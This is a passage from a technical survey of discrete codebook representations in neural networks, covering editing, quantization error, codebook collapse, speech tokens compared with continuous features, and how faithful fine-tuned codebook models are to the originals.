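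An adjustable strength also allows gradual edits. *SAEdit* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to change the embedding of one word, such as "woman", in an image generator's prompt. Raising the strength of the change makes the new attribute gradually more visible, and starting from the same random noise helps keep the rest of the picture the same. With codes, an editor could make such a gradual change only if the codebook contained codes for the steps in between.

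### Discrete and dense edits on the same task

Tamkin and colleagues didn't test a dense steering vector, and their results can't be compared with those from AxBench because the models, concepts and scoring differ. For a fair comparison, researchers could use one codebook model, compute a steering vector from the same passages that activate a topic code, and add it at the same heads, scaled to the same length as the code. They could then rate the texts generated with the code and with the vector for topic, fluency and faithfulness to the prompt.

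Lao Beyer and colleagues compare discrete and continuous tokens on one image-editing task, though the edits are automatic. Their program changes the tokens of an existing picture over a few hundred steps so that the picture more closely matches a text such as "a photo of a dog", as measured by CLIP. With discrete tokens, the program adjusts the continuous vectors and rounds them to the nearest codes at every step.

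The table gives two scores. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated pictures with real ones, and lower is better. The other score measures how well the pictures match the text, and higher is better. It comes from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that the program did not use.

| Tokens | FID | Match to the text |
|---|---|---|
| 32 discrete tokens | 15.1 | 2.53 |
| The same tokenizer, without rounding to codes | 17.1 | 3.05 |
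| 32 continuous tokens | 33.2 | 3.05 |
| A grid of discrete tokens | 34.3 | 2.42 |

Discrete tokens gave more realistic pictures, but continuous tokens gave pictures that matched the text better. Lao Beyer and colleagues suspect that rounding the edited vectors to codes stops the program from finding unnatural vectors that raise the CLIP score without improving the picture. But leaving out the rounding raised the FID by only 2 points, whereas switching to the continuous tokenizer raised it by 18, so most of the difference comes from how the tokenizers were trained rather than from rounding.

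Using discrete tokens wasn't enough to get a good FID either, since the grid of discrete tokens had the worst one. The number of tokens also mattered, and a version of TiTok with 128 discrete tokens had an FID of 22.3. None of these scores measures whether the edited picture kept the parts of the original that the text didn't mention, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of token allows more selective edits.

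## What is lost when a representation is made discrete

Replacing a vector with a code discards the difference between the two. The damage depends on how many codes there are, how well they fit the data, and whether the network can carry the missing information some other way.

### Bits and error

A sequence of T tokens from a codebook of K codes takes T log₂ K bits. Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, prove how the error shrinks as the codebook grows. For vectors with d coordinates between −1 and 1, and for the least favourable data, the smallest achievable squared error is, up to a constant factor,

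d / K^(2/d).

If K codes form a grid over d coordinates, each coordinate has about K^(1/d) levels, so the gap between levels is proportional to 1/K^(1/d). Each coordinate adds a squared error proportional to the square of that gap. Halving the gap therefore cuts the squared error to a quarter but takes 2^d times as many codes, which is four times as many for two coordinates and about 4.3 billion times as many for 32.

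Real vectors seldom fill the whole space, so a learned codebook can reduce error by placing codes where the vectors are. Suppose the vectors lie evenly along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and there are four codes. Rounding each coordinate separately to 0.25 or 0.75 wastes two codes, (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25), because no vector comes near them. The average squared error is 0.042. A learned codebook can put all four codes on the diagonal, which lowers the error to 0.010.

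Fang and colleagues also compared 13 quantizers on the vectors of one frozen image encoder. Each quantizer had 65,536 possible codes and used 512 tokens, or 8,192 bits, per picture. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance of the rebuilt pictures (lower is better) after the researchers adapted the decoder to each quantizer.

| Quantizer | Codes used | Squared error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
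| Plain learned codebook | 0.2% | 0.422 | 5.05 |
| Learned codebook with running averages | 65.5% | 0.217 | 0.99 |
| MMD VQ, a newer learned codebook | 99.9% | 0.201 | 0.86 |
| Finite scalar quantization | 100% | 0.272 | 1.23 |

The codebook updated with running averages left a third of its codes unused but still had a lower error than finite scalar quantization, which used all of its codes. Some of the same researchers developed MMD VQ, and the encoder was originally trained with a learned codebook, which may favour learned codebooks. But learned codebooks also did best when Fang and colleagues quantized pixels directly. Fixed grids may have done better in earlier comparisons partly because the learned codebooks left most of their codes unused.

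### The price in a language model

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much codebooks increased the loss of their 410-million-parameter Wikipedia model. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Next token correct |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| The same, 64 codes per attention head | 2.55 | 48.4% |
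| The same, 8 codes per attention head | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| The same, 100 codes per feedforward block | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% |

The version with eight codes per head, which supplied the topic codes in earlier sections, predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The typical probability it assigns to the correct token is about 28% lower than the original model's. It also generates text at about half the original's speed, even with a fast search for the nearest codes.

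Feedforward blocks were harder to quantize. Splitting each block's output into 16 pieces, with 64 active codes for each piece, lowered the loss to 2.57 but required 1,024 active codes per block for every token.

The state machine shows the same trade-off more clearly, because a generated transition is either valid or not. The table covers models with codebooks at every attention head and feedforward block. The third column gives the maximum information one codebook can transmit, which is the logarithm of the number of possible sets of active codes.

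| Active codes | Codebook size | Bits at most | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 13 | 63.65% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 39 | 76.32% |
| 16 | 20,000 | 184 | 91.53% |
| 128 | 20,000 | 1,112 | 95.82% |
| No codebook | – | 2,048 | 96.77% |

The model needed codebooks with over half the capacity of a feedforward block's dense output to perform within a percentage point of the original. The one-code model, which supplied the state codes in earlier sections, is the easiest to read but performs worst on the task.

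Average accuracy can hide this kind of damage. The one-code model predicted the next digit correctly 45.3% of the time, only about one percentage point less than the original, yet over a third of the transitions it generated were impossible. Most digits are unpredictable for any model, because every state has ten equally likely successors.

### Paths around the codebook

Training rewards a network for recovering information that its codes leave out, and the easiest way to do so is often through parts of the network that have no codebook. When Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks only at the attention heads of the state-machine model, with one active code per head, 96.39% of its transitions were valid. The feedforward blocks still produced dense vectors, so the network could track the state there. Someone who read only the attention codes might therefore miss much of how the model works.

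Even when every component has a codebook, information can still travel through the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. Tamkin and colleagues left it intact because it is important for training deep networks. Whatever an early layer adds to it stays available to later layers without passing through their codebooks.

Suppose an early code marks the subject of a sentence as a woman, and the last layer uses this to choose "she". The codebooks in between don't need a code for the subject's gender. A reader who searched those codebooks for one would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the model had dropped the information.

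### Combinations of codes

A combination of active codes can also carry information that can't be read from any single code. Suppose a codebook has four codes, two of which are active at a time. A network could use the six possible pairs to represent six animals. Code 1 would then be active for three of them, say horses, frogs and eagles. It would look inconsistent to a reader who collected its occurrences, even though every pair had an exact meaning.

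Activating more codes at once makes far more combinations of codes possible. These combinations may be part of how the extra codes restore accuracy, in which case the same change that improves accuracy would make the representation harder to interpret. Even a pair of codes with a clear meaning may occur too rarely to explain much, as Eaton and colleagues found with the Crafter agent.

### What the decoder fills in

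A decoder can guess what the codes leave open. The Z-tokens of Li and colleagues, a learned shorthand for long texts, rely on this heavily. Suppose one Z-token could stand for "economic reforms", "budget cuts" or "fiscal restructuring". The decompressor chooses among them in three ways:

- It reads the whole sequence of Z-tokens, and a neighbouring one about public debt might make "economic reforms" less likely.
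- It reads the text it has already written. After "enacted a major", the plural "budget cuts" no longer fits.
- It can output only tokens from the language model's original vocabulary, which helps to keep the result in normal language.

With a vocabulary of about 8,000, a Z-token carries at most 13 bits. At the lowest compression setting, it replaces 5.1 ordinary tokens on average, which leaves about 2.5 bits for each. Picking one token from an ordinary vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so the decompressor has to supply roughly 12.5 bits per token from its knowledge of English.

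The reconstruction scores also suggest that the decompressor relies heavily on the preceding text. Li and colleagues report a BLEU score, which measures overlap in short runs of words, of 99.3 out of 100 at this setting. But when the decompressor had to continue from its own output, it scored 58.2 on texts of length 100 and 37.7 on texts of length 500. The 99.3 was presumably measured with the correct text supplied up to each word. If so, much of that score came from the supplied text rather than the codes.

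The codes can still be good enough for some purposes. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, the score was 33.4 with the compressed texts and 32.2 with the uncompressed ones. It was only 16.2 when the vocabulary was limited to 1,000 Z-tokens, which means three fewer bits per Z-token.

As with text recovered from a dense embedding, a reader can't easily tell which details came from the codes and which the decoder filled in. One check is to decode the same codes several times with some randomness. Details that change between versions were probably not in the codes, though a decoder that assigns high probability to a wrong detail can produce it every time.

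### Codebook collapse

A learned codebook can end up using very few of its codes, which researchers call codebook collapse. In ordinary training, a code moves only when it is the nearest one to some vector, so a code that starts far from the data may never move. Meanwhile, the encoder adapts to the codes already in use.

The number of codes in use can make a codebook look healthier than it is, because some may hardly ever occur. A better measure is perplexity,

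exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of vectors that receive code i. It equals K if the network uses all K codes equally, and 1 if it always uses the same one. Four codes with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% have a perplexity of only 1.18.

*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) describes a model whose image tokenizer used only 237 of its 4,375 codes on patches that contained part of a star or galaxy, with a perplexity of 28. The model's tokenizer for spectra used all 1,024 of its codes, with a perplexity of 934.

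Low codebook use isn't always a fault. The image tokenizer's perplexity was only 5 on patches of sky, which is reasonable because most of them are empty. In the state-machine model of Tamkin and colleagues, the first feedforward block used just 11 of its 10,000 codes. They appear to mark the ten digits and probably one other symbol, which makes this one of the easiest codebooks in the model to read. But starting with fewer codes lowered accuracy, so the unused ones may have helped during training.

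### Remedies for collapse and their effect on readers

*Beyond Stationarity* (2026) lists several remedies. SoundStream, the audio compressor, replaces rarely used codes with vectors picked at random from the current data. Other systems use codes with fewer dimensions or add a penalty when codes are too similar. SimVQ computes every code from one shared matrix, so updating the codes in use also moves the unused ones. For large codebooks, *Group-Wise Optimization for Self-Extensible Codebooks in Vector Quantized Models* (2025) describes starting the codes at the centres of clusters in a pretrained model's features.

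Researchers design these remedies to improve reconstruction, but some may make codes harder to read. The clearest example is forcing a network to use all its codes equally. Suppose 70% of image patches show sky and 10% each show stars, galaxies and planets. With four codes, each must cover 25% of the patches. Sky fills two codes and most of a third, so most of the stars, galaxies and planets have to share the fourth instead of each having their own.

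Sarkar and Magimai-Doss tried a quantizer of this sort on animal calls. They trained their Gumbel-softmax version with a loss that encourages even use of its 50 codes, and it identified call types much less accurately than the plain nearest-code version.

A gentler approach helps rare codes get selected without requiring them to be common. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, trained language models with a sparse set of features built in. In early experiments, up to 90% of the features fell out of use. They then rescaled each feature's score by its own running mean and spread, which solved the problem while leaving rare features rare. They argue that useful features should have very uneven frequencies, as words do.

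Finite scalar quantization uses a fixed grid, so idle codes can't drift away from the data. But according to *LGQ* (2026), the grid also can't adapt to the data. A finite scalar quantization code such as (3, 1, 4, 2, 5) can be read as a setting on each of five scales, which makes it look more readable than an arbitrary index, but the reconstruction loss doesn't require each scale to track one property.

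A fixed set of codes may not seriously handicap readers, though. Mack and colleagues compute their feature directions from a fixed formula instead of learning them. In their tests of whether a few features can identify a concept, these features did at least as well as a sparse autoencoder's.

Fully used codebooks also take people longer to describe. At a minute per code, one person would need about 27 working weeks to describe 65,536 codes. The collapsed codebook in Fang and colleagues' comparison had only about 130 codes in use, which someone could describe in an afternoon, but it had twice the error.

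### Speech tokens against continuous features

Speech offers the most direct comparisons, because researchers can give the same model either dense vectors or tokens made from them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features*, took vectors from the last layer of speech models such as WavLM and fed them to language models. For the discrete version they sorted the vectors into 2,000 clusters, removed repeats and merged frequent sequences into a vocabulary of 6,000 tokens. These are the results for WavLM and Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters:

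| Measure | Discrete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Word errors, clean recordings | 2.96% | 1.65% |
| Word errors, noisy recordings | 9.13% | 5.43% |
| Phoneme errors | 7.02% | 10.44% |
| Keywords recognised | 97.92% | 97.34% |
| Speaker's intention recognised | 66.96% | 85.57% |
| Emotion recognised | 36.12% | 65.87% |

The tokens lose the most accuracy on emotion, which depends on fine differences in tone and timing. They do better on phonemes, perhaps because the clusters already correspond roughly to speech sounds. Wang and colleagues estimate that a second of speech takes 819,200 bits as dense vectors and at most 650 as tokens. Much of the dense total is redundant, so removing over 99.9% of the bits reduces accuracy by a far smaller percentage. Training with tokens also took about a quarter as long as training with dense vectors.

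Part of the gap may arise because the tokens are hard to learn from. In a test with a smaller language model and vectors from HuBERT, Wang and colleagues trained the model to transcribe the recordings before training it to recognise intentions. The transcription training raised accuracy from 57.0% to 66.4% with tokens and from 76.8% to 81.2% with dense vectors. This narrowed the gap from about 20 percentage points to 15 without changing the tokens.

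Discrete tokens also performed worse than continuous features in other benchmarks, but the size of the gap varied. The survey *Discrete Audio Tokens* found that continuous features consistently performed better, and that tokens did badly when training data were scarce. With WavLM tokens, the word error rate was 6.0% for English with 960 hours of training speech, 22.0% for Basque with 116 hours and 58.9% for Welsh with eight hours. However, the languages differ in more than the amount of data.

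The gap was much smaller in *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), which concerns speakers with impaired control of their speech muscles. Ordinary k-means tokens raised the word error rate from 22.85% to 24.29% on one data set and from 8.94% to 9.66% on another.

The information lost also depends on the language. *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize* (2026) found that in Mandarin and Yorùbá, where pitch can distinguish one word from another, quantization damages tone more than it damages consonants and vowels.

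Speech tokens can preserve the words while losing almost all of the voice. In *The WER Trap*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a tokenizer to preserve what a speech recogniser needs, using only five tokens per second from a codebook of 16,384, or 70 bits per second. The tokens still gave low word error rates, but speech rebuilt from them was unintelligible, even when the decoder received the exact timing.

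Zhang and colleagues argue that higher-rate tokens trained in the same way can produce good speech only because they carry acoustic detail that the training was not meant to preserve. If so, describing those tokens as units of linguistic content would leave out part of what they contain.

### Which model do the codes explain?

Fine-tuning with codebooks produces a new network, so the codes may show how that network works but not how the original did. Tamkin and colleagues also froze the original weights and trained only the codebooks, either on the usual training loss or to reconstruct the activations. The figures are percentages of correct next tokens for the two text models and of valid transitions for the state machine, all with codebooks at the attention heads only.

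| Model | No codebooks | Whole network trained | Only codebooks trained | Codebooks trained only to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 56.2 | 57.9 | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Wikipedia | 50.5 | 46.2 | 31.2 | 28.4 |
| State machine | 96.8 | 96.4 | 58.5 | 43.4 |

The frozen networks did markedly worse, so codes fitted this way miss much of what the original vectors did. These figures may exaggerate the difficulty, because Tamkin and colleagues didn't tune each version exhaustively. On the children's stories, for example, codebooks trained only to rebuild activations unexpectedly did better than ones trained to predict text.

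Codes fitted to a model without changing it, like those of Garg and colleagues, describe the original model, but like sparse features, they may encode distinctions that the model does not use.

The fine-tuned model inherits some ability from the original. When Tamkin and colleagues started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, accuracy on Wikipedia fell from 46.2% to 38.5%. But this doesn't guarantee that the fine-tuned model uses the same methods as the original. Two models that each predict 47% of tokens correctly could in principle be right on entirely different tokens. Comparing the two models' predictions on the same passages, especially their mistakes, would be a better test than comparing their accuracy.

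One reply is that the readable model is worth having for its own sake. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that slower generation may be acceptable in exchange for better interpretability or control, and a higher loss could be acceptable for the same reason. Someone who needs the ability of a 160-million-parameter model could run the 410-million-parameter one with codebooks instead. This is a good argument if people will use the codebook model itself. It doesn't help an investigator who wants to know why a model already in use behaved as it did, since fine-tuning with codebooks may have changed that behaviour.

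Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile also depends on how much larger models cost to train. Mack and colleagues estimate that their models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, cost 8 to 14 times as much to train as ordinary models of similar ability, and that models with mostly zero weights, another readable design, cost 100 to 1,000 times as much. Their features beat a sparse autoencoder's at steering and in detailed causal tests, and the feedforward blocks compute with them. But the features have continuous strengths, so they aren't codes in the strict sense, and the bottlenecks sit only in front of the feedforward blocks, so the attention layers still read dense vectors.
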